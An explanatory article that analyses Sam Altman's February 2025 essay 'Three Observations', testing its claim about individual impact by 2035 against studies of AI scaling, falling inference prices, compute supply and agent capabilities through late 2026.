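# Sam Altman's claim that within a decade everyone may accomplish more than today's most impactful person

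## What Altman wrote, and when

*Three Observations* is a short essay on the economics of artificial intelligence that Sam Altman published on his personal blog on 9 February 2025. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of the essay is about how AI models improve, how fast they get cheaper, and how that could affect work and prices. Altman goes much further in one sentence, where he writes that in a decade "perhaps everyone on earth" will be able to accomplish more than "the most impactful person can today."

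The sentence has a paragraph to itself, just before the three observations that give the essay its title. Altman doesn't name the most impactful person of 2025 or explain how to measure impact. A president and a biologist with a Nobel Prize are both plausible candidates, and they would set very different standards. He does give a date, early 2035, and he compares what everyone will be able to do then with what the most impactful person can do *today*. So the claim could come true even if a few people are still far ahead of everybody else. The claim is also about what people will be capable of, whether or not they do it.

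### The argument in order

Altman starts from OpenAI's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. He acknowledges that AGI is "a weakly defined term" and loosely describes it as a system that can handle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields." That wording would make it hard to say when AGI had arrived. A footnote adds that he doesn't mean to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its partner and investor. He needed this disclaimer because the contract between the two companies attached consequences to the arrival of AGI.

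Altman describes AGI as, in one sense, another tool in a series that includes electricity, the transistor, the computer and the internet. But he also finds it hard not to think that "this time it's different", and he imagines a world that cures all diseases and leaves people more time with their families. The claim comes right after this passage and reads more like the last item in a list of hopes than the conclusion of an argument.

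Altman then makes three observations. The intelligence of a model grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. The social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. *Compute* means computing power, whether a company uses it to train a model or to run the finished model for users, which engineers call inference. Companies usually charge users by the *token*, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. Altman's first observation mostly concerns how to make frontier models more capable, and his second concerns how soon the capabilities of earlier frontier models become cheap.

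Altman concludes that if his three observations continue to hold, "the impacts on society will be significant." That is much weaker than the claim a few lines earlier. He never explains in the essay how falling prices would lead to a world in which everyone can accomplish more than the most impactful person of 2025.

Altman comes closest to explaining how this could happen in his passage on AI agents, which are usually defined as systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. His example is a software engineering agent that could eventually do most of what an engineer with a few years at a top company can do, on tasks up to a couple of days long. He says the agent "will not have the biggest new ideas", will be surprisingly bad at some things, and will need a lot more supervision than the usual definition suggests. But he then asks readers to imagine a thousand of these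 junior co-workers, or a million, in every field of knowledge work. Directing a junior staff of that size is a sensible account of how one person might get more done. It supports the claim about the most impactful person less well, because some of the most impactful people presumably got there through big new ideas, which Altman expects these agents to lack.

He compares AI to the transistor, a scientific discovery that spread into almost every corner of the economy and whose gains were "very widely distributed". He doesn't expect the change to come all at once, and predicts that people in 2025 will spend their time much as they did in 2024. In the long run he expects huge changes, including jobs that may look little like today's.

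Altman thinks that if intelligence becomes plentiful, the scarce things will be "agency, willfulness, and determination", along with the judgment to decide what is worth doing. He made a similar point in *DALL•E 2* (2022), a blog post about OpenAI's image generator, which described a world where good ideas, rather than specific skills, limit what people can do. In *Three Observations* he calls AGI "the biggest lever ever on human willfulness". The image is slightly awkward for a claim about everyone, because a lever multiplies whatever force someone applies, and people differ in willfulness.

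Altman also expects the effects to be uneven. He writes that some industries will change very little, while science may speed up so much that this outweighs every other effect. Many goods will become far cheaper, but the prices of land and luxury goods may rise "even more dramatically".

The last third of the essay is political. Altman considers the technical road "fairly clear" and is less certain about public policy and public opinion. He wants to lean towards individual empowerment, even if that means accepting some trade-offs in safety, because the other likely path he can see is authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. He grants that technology does not bring equality by itself, and suggests a "compute budget", an allowance of AI use for everyone on earth, though he thinks very low prices might have the same effect. He closes with the aim that by 2035 anyone "should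 be able to marshall the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025".

### Prediction, forecast and goal

People easily run together three things Altman wrote about the power of individuals, and each needs its own test.

Altman hedged his prediction with "perhaps" and gave no probability, so he could have had ten percent in mind or sixty. If most people plainly can't do what he described when 2035 arrives, he will not strictly have been wrong, and nobody can fairly accuse him of breaking a promise. Readers can still examine whether the claim's premises hold and whether the world is moving that way.

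The sentence about the lever is a weaker forecast, and Altman states it without any "perhaps". He wrote that AGI will "enable individual people to have more impact than ever before, not less." The sentence doesn't give a date, say "everyone", or make a comparison with the most impactful person alive. It would be true if most people could do modestly more or, read literally, if a few thousand company founders could do enormously more. Someone can consistently accept this forecast and reject the claim.

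The closing line about 2035 is a goal. Although "should" can also express a prediction, as in "the train should be here by six", Altman goes on to say that everyone "should have access to unlimited genius", that a great deal of talent lacks the resources to express itself, and that good things will follow "if we change that". People talk this way about something they want to bring about. The technology news site The Decoder also read the line as a goal, in *"Unlimited genius" for all* (2025).

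The goal also differs from the claim in substance, because it concerns the intellectual capacity a person can use rather than what the person accomplishes. Taken literally, it would give each of the world's roughly eight billion people the equivalent of about eight billion minds. Even if the world fully reached that goal, the claim could still fail if people were held back by a lack of money, permission or cooperation from others.

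Altman's "perhaps" was lost in retelling, most clearly in the headline of PC Gamer's *In a mere decade 'everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing...*, which starts the quotation just after that word. The article itself quotes the full sentence, including "perhaps", and its writer openly doubts the whole vision. The headline is not strictly a misquotation, but anyone who read only the headline saw an unqualified prediction.

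Other outlets misreported more than the hedge. According to The Independent's *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says human-level intelligence is coming*, Altman wrote that AGI "will be available to everyone within the next decade". He did not write that, and the newspaper seems to have combined the decade in his claim with the universal access in his goal. BGR's *Sam Altman on how life will change once AGI steals your job* (2025) dated the goal to 2025, surely by mistake, which turned a ten-year aim into one for the current year. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025) applied his remark about not having the biggest new ideas to AGI systems in general, but he had made it about a single kind of software agent. Unlike the other errors, this one makes him sound more cautious than he was.

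### February 2025

The essay came out after DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, had shaken investors in American AI companies. In January it had released R1, a model that it had supposedly trained at a fraction of the usual cost. Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing to spend more than ever. On 21 January, OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure in the United States. SiliconANGLE also mentioned reported talks over a $40 billion funding round.

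These two pieces of news were in tension, because if a startup could make a strong model cheaply, it was unclear why anyone would need $500 billion. *Three Observations* answers that a given level of AI keeps getting cheaper, while spending more keeps producing higher levels. The Decoder therefore suggested reading the essay as "a soothing pill for investors", which seems at least partly right. Altman ends his third observation by saying he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. That belief is convenient for a company that is raising money, though it may still be true.

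Altman's public tone varied that winter. In *Reflections*, an early January post, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that the first agents might "join the workforce" during 2025. Two weeks later, he tried to quiet online rumours that OpenAI had already secretly achieved AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*. By the start of February, he was conceding that the company needed a new approach to open source, the news agency AFP reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025). The essay's line about "open-sourcing more" echoes that concession.

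Altman also had a political audience, since he posted the essay on the eve of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) dates this meeting of heads of state, companies and researchers to 10 and 11 February. OpenAI had set out its plans for the week, including an event on the economics of AI, in *OpenAI at the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025). The day before the essay appeared, Altman had urged the European Union, in Le Monde, to make room for AI development, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*.

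Altman published the essay on the day of the Super Bowl, during which OpenAI ran its first television advertisement. The technology writer M.G. Siegler read the essay just before the game and wrote in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations* that it seemed to be a personal blog post but also read like an official one from OpenAI, with the company's talking points.

The text supports Siegler's reading. Altman writes "we" almost throughout, explains why "we" launch products early, and reassures Microsoft in the footnote. He thanks Josh Achiam, Boaz Barak and Aleksander Madry, who all worked at OpenAI, for reviewing drafts. Reporters read the post the same way, and BGR called it a "mission statement". It is therefore reasonable to read the essay as a guide to how OpenAI's leadership saw the future, but less reasonable to read it as a commitment, because it doesn't bind the company to do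 anything by any date.

### Earlier and later versions

Altman had been developing the ideas in this essay for years. In "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021), he predicted that AI would do more and more of the world's work, and proposed taxing large American companies and private land so that every adult citizen could share the proceeds. In "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, might be only "a few thousand days" away, though it could take longer. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, calculated that "a few thousand days" could mean any date from December 2032 to February 2052.

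The 2024 essay also described a future in which "everyone's lives can be better than anyone's life is now", a line OpenAI reused in *Introducing the Intelligence Age*, its page about the Super Bowl advertisement. The claim in *Three Observations* also compares everyone in the future with the most fortunate person today, but it is about what people can do rather than how well they live.

Altman has since written more cautiously on the point. In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, he called it "a striking change" that one person would get much more done in 2030 than in 2020, and added that experts would probably still be much better than novices. A year later, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, listed "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of the company's three main goals. The comparison with the most impactful person appears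 in neither text.

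## The three observations about the economics of AI

Together, Altman's three observations form an argument for investing in AI. He claims that more capable models need ever more resources, that older capabilities keep getting cheaper, and that further gains are valuable enough to justify the spending. Researchers have measured the falling prices many times, but few have measured the value of further gains.

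### Intelligence and resources

Altman's first observation in *Three Observations* is that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it." As a formula, this is

I = a·ln R

where I is intelligence, R is resources (mainly training compute, data and inference compute) and a is a constant. If resources grow from R₁ to R₂, intelligence rises by a·ln(R₂/R₁), which depends only on the ratio between the two. Each equal gain therefore needs the same multiple of resources. Suppose that ten times the resources adds ten points of intelligence. A developer that has already spent $100 million must spend $1 billion to gain the first ten points, $10 billion to gain ten more, and $100 billion for another ten. Altman writes that a company can "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". On this formula that is true, but each extra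 dollar buys less than the one before.

Altman bases the observation on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to past training runs to predict how a model's error will fall as compute, data and model size grow. Error here means how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. In the early and influential *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that error falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent. With such a small exponent, the curve looks much like a logarithm over a few orders of magnitude of compute, so Altman's shorthand is reasonable as a description of error.

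The logarithmic relationship is less reasonable as a description of intelligence, which has no agreed unit. Adam Rogers raised this objection in 2025, as did Gregory Lewis in August 2026. Someone could measure a model's intelligence by its exam scores, the length of the tasks it can finish or the money it can earn. The same series of models might follow a logarithm on one of these scales and a straight line on another. The choice of scale also matters for the third observation, which is about "linearly increasing intelligence".

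The research organisation Epoch AI has built one candidate for a common scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The rate for models without this kind of reasoning is 6 points a year. Altman's formula predicts a straight line if resources grow by the same multiple every year, so the index is at least consistent with the formula.

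However, a scale built from test scores ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tested a similar scale by removing six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed. But Zhu used the scale to estimate how fast AI prices were falling, and without those benchmarks the estimated rate dropped by a third to more than a half, depending on the statistical method. Any claim that intelligence is rising *linearly* also depends on the distances between models.

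Altman's formula also leaves out better training methods. In December 2026 Kaplan, by then chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent growth in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress. He added that Anthropic had trained most of the models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were usually too high.

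A simple way to include this is I = a·ln(E·R), where E is the efficiency of the methods, so doubling E helps as much as doubling R. The outlook is therefore better than in Altman's version, because a company can improve its models without multiplying its budget. Progress is also harder to predict, since researchers have no comparable law for when better methods will appear. Compute still matters for finding better methods, and Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

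### The 150-fold example

Altman's second observation is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He compares this with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. That is about 1.6x a year. Over three years, Altman's rate would make a given level of AI 1,000 times cheaper, compared with four times cheaper at the Moore's law rate.

He illustrates the rate with OpenAI's prices, writing that the price per token dropped about 150x between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. The prices don't support this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 and $5 for GPT-4o, a sixfold drop. OpenAI charges more for output tokens than for input tokens, and Epoch AI blends the two prices into one for each model. By that measure, GPT-4 cost $37.50 and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at launch, a fivefold drop. A new version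 of GPT-4o in August 2024 cost $4.38, which makes the drop about 8.6x.

The 150x figure fits a different model, GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024. Its input price was 15 cents per million tokens, 200 times lower than GPT-4's, and its blended price was roughly 140 times lower. Altman presumably meant this smaller model or conflated it with GPT-4o.

GPT-4o mini is the better comparison because the observation is about the price of a *given level* of AI, and GPT-4o mini scores almost the same as the original GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (126.9 against 126.2). But a 140-fold price drop in 16 months is about 40x a year. The drop from GPT-4 to GPT-4o at launch is about 4x a year. Neither rate is close to tenfold a year, so the rule needs better evidence than this example.

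### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI's first study of the question tracked the price per token of models that could match a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price fell 9x to 900x a year, depending on the benchmark and score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40x a year. The study covered April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

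Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) later cast doubt on these numbers. It acknowledges that the study didn't account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. It puts the overall trend at "very roughly" 5x to 10x a year.

Reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive to use, because they write so many tokens before answering. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the whole cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 5x to 10x a year. Their estimates for science and mathematics were fairly solid, but their main analysis had only 13 data points for software engineering, and the margin of error was wide enough to include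 no fall.

In September 2026, Epoch published a more careful study of its own, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that this cost had fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent on the PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model could do it for 0.04 cents a question.

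Zhu's result is the outlier. Zhu built a price index from thousands of posted prices, similar to the indices statisticians use for computers, to estimate how the price of a model with the same capability changes over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell by about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, only slightly faster than Moore's law. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall.

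| Source | What the study priced | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | A token from a model that reaches a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9x to 900x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | about 13x |
| Zhu | A token at a given capability, across the models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7x |

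The studies disagree partly because they assume different customers. Epoch and Gundlach's team measure prices for a customer who has a fixed task and switches to the cheapest model that can do it. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are poor value. Over the period Zhu studied, the average posted price rose slightly while the models became much more capable, so customers who kept paying for a typical model got a better one for about the same money.

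This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell by only about 37 or 57 percent a year, depending on the level. Some of the remaining difference is probably because newer models often need far fewer tokens to solve the same hard problem, which a price per token doesn't reflect. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, a score of about 27 percent took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, according to Epoch's article on inference costs. Zhu tried to estimate prices per completed task and couldn't establish that they fell, but that part of the study had token counts from only one point in time and covered few of the cheapest models.

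The cost of a capability also falls faster when the capability is new. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls 75x a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7x a year two years later. Gundlach's team found a similar pattern, with costs falling 31x a year for the highest band of scores on the science test and 1.7x for the lowest. A study that concentrates on recent achievements will therefore report a faster fall than one that includes a lot of older, easier work.

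AI companies may also be selling at a loss, in which case investors are partly subsidizing the low prices. The best evidence against this being the main cause of falling prices comes from open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score still fell about 4.6x a year among the best-value open-weight models. They estimate that better algorithms alone account for about 3x a year.

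Altman's tenfold rule is about right for someone who wants a fixed, testable task done as cheaply as possible, which is close to what he wrote. It does not apply to the average AI bill, and some capabilities may not keep getting cheaper at this rate for ten years.

The rule also doesn't apply to the best models. Gundlach's team found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, though this estimate relies on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. This cost can rise even as prices fall. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the best score costs ten times as much. Similarly, Du found that list prices clearly fell for cheap models but showed no clear trend for flagships. However, Du sorts models into these tiers partly by price, which hides some of the decline, because a flagship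 that becomes cheap enough no longer counts as one.

### Why the value has to be super-exponential

In his third observation, Altman calls the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential in nature". His case for continued investment needs a claim this strong because, under his first observation, spending must grow tenfold for each fixed gain in intelligence. If value rose only in proportion to intelligence, each tenfold increase in spending would add the same fixed amount of value, and companies would soon stop investing.

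Ordinary exponential growth might not be enough either. Suppose that value V grows exponentially with intelligence, so that V = exp(kI) for some constant k. Putting in I = a·ln R from the first observation gives

V = exp(k·a·ln R) = R^(ka)

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so value grows only as a power of resources, with exponent ka. If ka is less than 1, returns diminish. With ka = 0.5, for example, a hundred times the resources produces only ten times the value. If ka is more than 1, value grows faster than resources, which makes the spending much easier to justify. The essay doesn't indicate which case applies.

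A super-exponential function gets around this. If V = exp(I²), then

V = exp(a²·(ln R)²) = R^(a²·ln R)

Now the exponent grows as resources grow, so value eventually outgrows every fixed power of R. But this can require a very large increase in resources. If a is 0.3, the exponent doesn't reach 1 until resources are about 67,000 times their starting level, where I is zero.

Nobody can test this observation on its own, because intelligence has no agreed unit. But the first and third observations together imply a relationship between resources and value, which can be tested without one. In the example above, each doubling of resources multiplies value by more than the previous doubling did. If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, every doubling would multiply it by the same amount. Economists could in principle look for this difference.

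Altman gives no evidence for the third observation. One reason to expect value to rise steeply is that small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, it will do so about 90 percent of the time. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make an unreliable agent useful. But this effect levels off as success approaches 100 percent, so it explains a jump in value on particular tasks, not endless super-exponential growth.

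Revenue is the closest measure of value that companies report. According to the writer Benjamin Todd in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Customers clearly find these models worth paying for. But revenue leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, and it grows when a company finds new customers as well as when its models improve, so it can't show that each doubling of resources is worth more than the last.

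Altman concluded that investment would keep growing, and so far it has. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026, double that of a year earlier.

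In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. That is still exponential growth, but rising investment mostly reflects what investors expect, and they could be wrong about the returns.

### The charge of hype

Measurements by people outside OpenAI have largely supported the tenfold rule, although The Decoder's reading of the essay as reassurance for investors may make readers suspect that its economics are hype. The 150x figure, as Altman described it, was an exaggeration, whether or not he intended it.

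In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little, which also counts against the idea that forecasts of this period were mostly hype. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, missed by the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that level by July. Todd was more bullish than most and predicted a top score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

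The exception was company leaders, whom Todd found slightly too optimistic. Altman is one of them, so it makes sense to discount his forecasts a little, though much less than his critics suggested in early 2025. Todd's scores cover only a year and a half, and they are a much better guide to how capable AI models will become than to what everyone will accomplish with them.

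## Whether cheap intelligence would let everyone accomplish more

Falling AI prices directly help only with access, which requires a device, a connection and enough money for a model that is good enough for the task. To accomplish more, a person also has to know what to ask for and recognise a bad answer. Acting on the answer may then take money, land, a laboratory, a licence or other people's consent.

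Even access is expensive for the heaviest users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI agents a day, more than the world economy produces per person in a year. The same work would cost about $23 a day by late 2029 if its price fell tenfold a year, but still more than $200 a day in 2035 if its price fell by 40 percent a year, as in Zhu's price index.

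### Outdoing 2025 or outranking everyone else

In absolute terms, the claim is that an ordinary person in 2035 could get more done than the most impactful person could in 2025. Gains like this have happened before in narrow fields. A student with a laptop can do more arithmetic in a minute than any nineteenth-century astronomer did in a lifetime, and the laptop is no less useful when other students have one too.

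But a lot of impact is relative. An American president is powerful because there is only one, and because millions of other people carry out or live under the president's decisions. Audiences have a similar limit. If people pay attention to 200 others on average, the average person has an audience of 200, and no amount of intelligence can give everybody the audience of a famous politician.

Altman compares what people will accomplish only with what the most impactful person of 2025 can, so his claim is fairly plausible for software, proofs and designs, but close to impossible for high office, fame or land. Discoveries fall somewhere in between, because only one person or team can be first to prove a theorem, and a proof anybody could get for a dollar wouldn't bring its author much influence.

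"Everyone" is ambiguous too. The claim could be true only in the weak sense that any one person could outdo the most impactful people of 2025 if the other eight billion didn't try at the same time. A lottery works the same way, since any ticket holder can win but they can't all win.

### Resources and institutions

Soon after the essay appeared, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the claim is physically impossible because there isn't enough matter within reach for everyone to do so much. He granted that Altman presumably meant something looser. Some of the most impactful people of 2025 ran car companies, armies or national budgets. Eight billion people can't each run a car company, partly because there wouldn't be enough steel or customers.

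Altman gives the best reply in *The Gentle Singularity*, where he expects energy as well as intelligence to become abundant in the 2030s. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. Going from a million robots to one for each person takes about 13 doublings. If the first million were ready in 2027, when Altman thought useful robots might arrive, the number would have to double about every seven months to get there by 2035. Even then, each person would have only one robot, which is far less than it takes to run a car company.

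So robots could weaken the objection, but probably not within the decade. A simpler reply is that some great accomplishments need hardly any materials. A mathematician needs very little beyond computing power, so the objection barely applies to mathematics.

The Decoder objected that intellectual ability doesn't automatically benefit society, because ideas often meet resistance in political, economic and cultural institutions. Someone with a brilliant plan for a city's transport still needs the city to adopt it.

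Institutions also take time, and a simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives the effect. Suppose that thinking takes up a share p of a project, and AI makes the thinking s times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up a fraction p of the time a project needs, faster thinking can make the whole project at most 1/(1 − p) times faster. If a new drug takes four years of research and six of trials and approval, even instant research would make the project only 1.67 times faster. If thinking is 99 percent of the work, as it may be for a mathematical proof, the limit is 100 times. Cheap intelligence should therefore produce extraordinary individual accomplishments first in fields where people need little beyond thought.

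Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do. They use the example of clinical trials too, but complain that people usually stop the discussion once they have identified the bottleneck. They would ask whether regulators could work faster, or whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. This is the best reply to The Decoder, because people made these institutions and can change them. But reforming a drug regulator takes many people, so even someone with unlimited genius could write the proposal and would still have to wait for others to act.

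### The arithmetic of the 2035 goal

Altman published no calculation behind his goal that anyone in 2035 should command the intellectual capacity of everyone in 2025, but his tenfold rule gives a result very close to it. If a sum of money bought AI work equal to one person's thinking in 2025, and the price then fell tenfold a year for ten years, the same sum in 2035 would buy 10¹⁰ times as much. That equals the thinking of ten billion people, compared with the roughly eight billion alive in 2025.

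The result depends enormously on the rate:

| Yearly fall in price | Minds in 2035 for the 2025 price of one |
|---|---|
| 40 percent (about 1.7x) | about 165 |
| 5x | about 10 million |
| 10x | 10 billion |
| 13x | about 140 billion |

All four rates are within the range researchers have measured, though none of those studies covers ten years. The price also falls more slowly as a capability gets older. If it fell tenfold a year for two years and then at Roodman and Bye's rate of 4.7x a year for eight, the result would be about 24 million minds.

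The starting point is also generous, because no AI system in early 2025 could do everything an ordinary person's mind can do, at any price. If the first such system arrived in 2027 at the assumed price, only eight years of falling prices would remain, and the tenfold rule would give 100 million minds. The calculation also treats humanity's intellectual capacity as one average mind multiplied by eight billion, although much of that capacity comes from specialists who know different things.

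These numbers apply to a single customer paying the going price. Giving eight billion minds to each of the world's eight billion people at once would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ minds.

Computing supply is very unlikely to grow that much. Epoch AI's growth rate for newly sold AI chips, 2.5x a year, compounds to roughly 9,500x over a decade, and Gundlach and colleagues' rate for better algorithms, 3x a year, compounds to 59,000x. Together they multiply the supply by about 560 million. Nobody knows how many people's thinking the world's AI chips could have replaced in early 2025, but suppose the number was ten million. The supply in 2035 would then be equivalent to about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ minds, which is too few by a factor of 11,000. If algorithms improved sixfold a year instead, the shortfall would be only about 11x, so very fast progress could overturn this conclusion.

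The price calculation gave a much more hopeful result because it used the price that one more customer would pay. If every person on earth ordered eight billion minds, the chips and electricity would run out and the price would rise sharply.

Electricity is perhaps the harder limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so giving one person eight billion minds as efficient as brains would take 160 gigawatts, roughly a third of the average electricity use of the United States. Giving everybody that many at once would take more than 7,000 times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. AI could turn out to be far more efficient than a brain. Altman says an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours in 2025, which is what a brain uses in a minute, and some of those answers would have taken a person much longer. But even with all of that sunlight, the literal goal would need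 AI thousands of times more efficient than a brain.

Falling short of the goal by a factor of 11,000 would still leave each person with about 700,000 minds. That is close to the million junior co-workers Altman asked his readers to imagine, and more than almost any company employs.

### What agents could do by late 2026

Altman imagined a software agent that could do most tasks that take an engineer up to a couple of days. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures something similar. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and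 was doubling about every 3.6 months.

The exact length of agents' time horizons is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the estimates could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Even with the shorter horizons, agents could complete tasks that take people more than a working day in about half of attempts.

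Succeeding half the time is not very reliable for a co-worker, and real work is messier than METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Yet according to Udinmwen, those agents finished without help 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours.

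Those two results are compatible, because an agent can succeed at many long tasks and still fail at a fair number of short ones. Some of the failed tasks may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. Someone directing a thousand such agents would get a lot of good work mixed with a lot of bad, and would need to tell the two apart. That is easy if a computer can check the result, but otherwise it takes expertise, which most people lack in most fields.

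OpenAI's account of its own AI fits Altman's description of a junior colleague. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

Agents were weakest at judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended work, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their tests.

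Altman was too cautious about AI's capacity for big new ideas, at least in mathematics. He was talking only about a software agent, but by the end of 2026 AI had helped settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis.

### A mathematician and an engineer

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

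No mathematician in 2025 had a result to match it, so in one field a single person with AI arguably did surpass the best of 2025. But Alpöge was already a professional mathematician, and he worked for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic has models that it doesn't sell, and the published accounts don't establish which model he used or what the computing cost. He said that he had guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that his expertise mattered most early on. Nobody has shown that a beginner with the same model could have produced the result.

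Carter Church's case is closer to what Altman promised. Church is an engineer at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, so he used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a customer. He gave it a single blurry scan of a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The scan came from a 1969 French army journal. The model transcribed the marks and broke the code in about six hours. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) points out that transcription and codebreaking are normally done by different specialists.

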